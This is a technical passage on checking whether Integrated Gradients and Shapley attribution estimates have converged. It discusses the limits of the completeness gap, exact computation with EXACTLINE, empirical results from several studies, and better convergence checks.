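To find out how well the stopping rule works, one needs the exact integral. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to get it for networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. Their algorithm, EXACTLINE, cuts the line from baseline to input wherever the network's gradient can change:

1. It starts with the whole line as one piece.
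2. At the first ReLU layer, it finds where each unit's input crosses zero. If the input goes from $q$ at one end of the piece to $r$ at the other, the crossing is a fraction $-q/(r-q)$ of the way along, and the algorithm cuts the line there.
3. It passes the cut points through the layer and repeats the search at the next layer, separately within each piece.
4. The gradient is constant on each final piece. One gradient at the middle, multiplied by the change in each feature across the piece, gives that piece's exact contribution, and the contributions add up to IG.

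For the ReLU model at (5,2), the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 2 along the line, so the gradient changes only once, one third of the way along. It is (0,0) before that point and (1,−1) after it. Over the remaining two thirds of the line, $x_1$ rises by 3.33 and $x_2$ by 1.33, so these two gradients are enough to compute the exact attributions, (3.33, −1.33).

For max-pooling layers, the algorithm cuts the line where a different input becomes the largest. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows as $d^l$ for $l$ ReLU layers with $d$ units each. In practice, most units do not switch along a given line, and the algorithm often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

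Sotoudeh and Thakur used EXACTLINE to test the stopping rule on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they used a black baseline and the left rule with enough steps for the attributions to sum to approximately the output change, then compared the result with exact IG. In a second experiment, they ignored the gap and counted how many gradients each quadrature rule needed to come within 5% of the exact values.

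| Network | Mean error with steps chosen by completeness | Gradients for exact IG | Left rule, 5% error | Right rule, 5% error | Trapezoid rule, 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

Attributions that appeared to sum to the right total had average errors of 24% to 45%. This is the most direct evidence against relying on the gap, but it is unclear how far it applies to the 5% rule, because the paper's main text gives no numerical tolerance for "approximately" and a strict threshold might have produced smaller errors.

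In the second experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur found many lucky step counts. For example, five samples were very accurate but four or six were very inaccurate. They therefore counted a result only if it stayed within 5% for up to five more samples. A program that adds steps one at a time and stops when the gap first looks small lacks this safeguard, and each step count it tries is another chance to pass by luck.

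The average sample counts somewhat understate the number needed, because they exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples. The trapezoid rule needed fewer samples on average, but for every network it was less accurate than the left and right rules on some images.

EXACTLINE cannot check a transformer, because attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear. On networks it can check, it needs thousands of gradients per image, which is too many for routine use. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running it on a test set before deployment to learn how many steps the network needs, and then using that number.

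Feng and colleagues designed a graph network for which the necessary number of points is known in advance. They replaced its ReLUs and normalisation layers with polynomial operations, so that the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L-1$ for $L$ blocks. A Gauss–Legendre rule with $2^{L-1}$ points integrates it exactly. With four blocks and eight points, the gap fell to the level of rounding error. The bound on the polynomial's degree guarantees that each attribution is integrated exactly, which a zero gap alone would not. The network was less accurate than a standard one on four of five datasets, by less than one percentage point, and more accurate on the fifth.

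### When the gap and the attributions converge at different speeds

Two studies from 2026 plotted the gap alongside a direct measure of whether the attributions had converged. *GNN-VIEW*, the study of Earth-system models, used 50 random predictions and the 50 with the largest forecast errors. For each number of steps $m$, it measured the gap, as well as the correlation between the attributions computed with $m$ steps and those computed with $2m$. The attribution maps and the rankings of input variables were stable from four steps onward, although the gap at four steps sometimes exceeded 5%.

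They also examined two forecasts for Hurricane Laura more closely. With four steps, the attributions accounted for 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature and 98.8% of the change in predicted precipitation. A few precipitation attributions differed slightly in size from those computed with 64 steps, and two variables swapped places in the temperature ranking. For this model, the 5% rule was stricter than a user interested in the overall pattern would need. However, correlation is a lenient test, because it would still be 1 if doubling the steps raised every attribution by 10%.

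Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found that the gap can also be too lenient a check on convergence. Their method divides each IG attribution among the chains of neurons that lead from an input to the output. They tested its convergence on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,012 images of the digit 3. For one neuron in the first hidden layer, they followed the 16,384 chains from it through two further layers to the score for "3".

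The gap for the whole network was below 1% of the output change even with eight steps, the lowest number Liu, Ganguli and colleagues tried. But all 16,384 contributions were exactly zero on 179 of the images with eight steps and on 38 with 16 steps. So on at least 141 images, the eight evaluation points missed the part of the line where the neuron had an effect. The researchers also compared the strongest paths at each step count with those at 512 steps. With 64 steps, more than 90% matched on the vast majority of images. They therefore used 64 steps, although the gap alone would have required only eight.

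This result concerns paths inside a network. Pixel attributions might converge sooner because each one adds up many paths. But the result shows that a sum can be nearly correct while some of its parts are missing.

The same researchers needed far more steps for a vision transformer. For images of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% of the output change with 128 steps, 0.9% with 256 and 0.2% with 512. With 512 steps, the gaps for three other classes ranged from 0.05% to 1.1%, so a step count that is more than enough for one class may be barely enough for another. These figures are for the average over 50 images of each class, so positive gaps on some images can offset negative gaps on others, a second kind of cancellation.

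### When the output barely changes

The 5% rule divides the gap by the change in the output, so it becomes unreliable when that change is close to zero. Consider $f=x_1^2-0.99x_2$ from (0,0) to (1,1). The exact attributions are (1, −0.99), and the output rises by only 0.01. With 100 right-hand steps, the program returns (1.01, −0.99). One attribution is 1% too high and the other is exact, but the gap is 0.01, or 100% of the output change. Reducing it to 5% would take 2,000 steps.

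Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, dealt with this by pooling the gaps over all the inputs they explained:

$$\frac{\sum_n|\delta^{(n)}|}{\sum_n|f(x^{(n)})-f(x'^{(n)})|} .$$

Suppose 99 inputs each have an output change of 1 and a gap of 0.001, and one input has an output change of 0.01 and a gap of 0.01. The average relative gap is 1.1%, and almost all of that comes from the last input, because its output change is so small. The pooled gap, which is the total gap divided by the total output change, is 0.11%. Michiels and colleagues reported absolute gaps instead for two biological datasets in which near-zero output changes were more common.

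A pooled figure can hide individual failures, so it helps to look at the distribution too. On one of the biological datasets, the median absolute gap of ordinary IG was 0.003, but the largest was about 200,000 times the smallest. For a single prediction, one can also divide the gap by the sum of the absolute attributions. In the example above, this gives 0.5%, which describes the error better than 100%, although errors in individual attributions can still cancel in the gap.

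### Methods that force the correct sum

The completeness gap is informative about convergence for IG because a finite sum doesn't guarantee that the attributions add up to the correct total. Many Shapley estimators enforce that total, so their gap stays at zero however few samples they use.

| Method | Can too little computation cause a gap? | Likely cause of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| IG as a finite sum | Yes | Too few or badly placed steps |
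| Shapley sampling with separate orderings | Yes | Sampling noise |
| Permutation sampling with shared orderings | No | A programming error |
| KernelSHAP | No | A programming error |
| TreeSHAP | No | Rounding errors, or data in the wrong format |
| DeepSHAP | No | A layer without a suitable rule |

With shared orderings, the contributions in each ordering telescope to the correct total. KernelSHAP constrains its attributions to sum to the total, which is why it could give an unused feature a third of the credit and still have a gap of zero. DeepLIFT's rules preserve the total at every layer, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions that both sum correctly.

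Sampling methods are the clearest example of how attributions can sum correctly without being accurate. In the AND model, the attributions of the two features the model uses are equally uncertain whether each is estimated from its own 100 orderings or both from the same 100. With separate orderings, the errors are independent and usually leave a gap, but with shared orderings they are equal and opposite, so there is no gap. The gap therefore reflects the size of the errors only when the orderings are separate, and even then a single run gives only a noisy estimate.

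The completeness gap also can't detect a wrong causal graph or a poor surrogate model in causal integrated gradients, which Michiels and colleagues developed. The method uses the graph and a trained surrogate to pass credit from a feature to the features that influence it. Michiels and colleagues prove that the attributions sum to the output change whichever graph and surrogate the user supplies. Their gap halved with each doubling of the steps, which is good evidence that the numerical error was shrinking, but it would also have halved with a wrong graph.

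The shap library has an automatic additivity check for its tree and deep-network explainers. It adds the attributions to the reference output, compares the result with the model's prediction, and raises an error if they differ by more than a small tolerance. The check is useful for finding faults in the calculation:

- In very deep trees, it can detect the rounding errors that the original TreeSHAP algorithm accumulates.
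- In neural networks, it can detect layers that the software handles with a shortcut, such as attention or layer normalisation.
- It can also reveal that the user passed data in a different format from the training data, or compared attributions in log-odds with a prediction in probabilities.

Users can switch off a failing check, but since these methods should sum correctly by construction, a failure usually means that something is wrong with the calculation or its inputs. Passing the check is little evidence that the value function is appropriate, the background sample is large enough or the Rescale rule's bias is small.

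### Better checks

For IG, the simplest improvement is to double the number of steps and compare every attribution, not just the sum. The table shows this comparison for $x_1$ in the example with a gap of zero, using the right-endpoint rule. The exact attribution is 1.333.

| Steps | Attribution of $x_1$ | Change after doubling | Remaining error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | – | 2.667 | 0 |
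| 2 | 2.500 | 1.500 | 1.167 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.594 | 0.281 | 0.260 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.461 | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 32 | 1.396 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0 |

When the gradient is smooth, doubling the number of steps removes about half of the right-endpoint rule's error, so the change after each doubling is close to the error that remains. In a ReLU network the error falls less regularly, so it is safer to compare several step counts.

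When the number of steps doubles from $m$ to $2m$, the left, right and trapezoid rules reuse all the old points, so a program that has stored its gradients needs to compute only $m$ more. Gauss–Legendre points generally change with the number of steps, so the program has to start again.

Doubling the number of steps can fail as a check when both sums miss the same stretch of the line. In the digit network, if the points were evenly spaced right-hand points, the 38 images with contributions of zero at 16 steps would also have had contributions of zero at eight, and the two results would have agreed perfectly. Testing at least a few inputs with many more steps is therefore worthwhile.

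If the ranking matters more than the values, the natural measure is top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ largest attributions in one run that are also among the $k$ largest in the other. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues preferred it to measures that use the whole ranking because most of their paths contributed little or nothing, and the order of such paths is meaningless. *GNN-VIEW* avoids Spearman's rank correlation on full attribution maps for a similar reason, since the many near-zero entries would inflate it. When the features around rank $k$ are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap them and so change the overlap. Trying several values of $k$ helps show whether this has happened.

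For random estimators such as KernelSHAP, repeating the calculation with a different random seed for each run is the equivalent of doubling the steps. With 100 draws for the AND model, the attributions of the used features vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.065, although the gap is zero every time. Estimating this standard deviation from five runs leaves an uncertainty of about a third, and 20 runs reduce it to about a sixth. The average of the runs is also more accurate than a single run. Each run also needs new background rows if the spread is to include the error from the background sample.

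Repeated runs measure variance but not bias, so for a method such as DeepSHAP only a comparison with exact values can reveal the error. A program can evaluate every coalition for up to about 15 features, which form 32,768 coalitions. For larger inputs, one can combine the features into a dozen groups, treat each group as a single player, and compare the estimates with exact values for the groups. This tests the estimator on the real model, although the errors for individual features may be larger.

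A test that takes even less computation is to add a feature the model ignores. Its exact attribution is zero under a baseline or marginal value function, so any other value from KernelSHAP is error. In the AND model this error is typically about 0.04, somewhat less than the error for the features the model uses, so the test gives a rough, low estimate of their error. The test doesn't work for IG or permutation sampling, which give an unused feature zero even when their other attributions are inaccurate.

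None of these comparisons show whether the attributions depend on what the model has learned, because a network with random weights satisfies completeness just as well as a trained one. *GNN-VIEW* therefore replaced its model's weights with random ones, using five seeds, and recomputed the attributions. In the hurricane example, the random models' attributions resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's. The trained model's attribution maps barely correlated with the spatial pattern of the input, but variables with larger input values tended to receive more of the attribution. To test whether the attributions merely followed the size of the inputs, *GNN-VIEW* removed each input variable in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. The attributions matched these changes better than the size of the inputs did.
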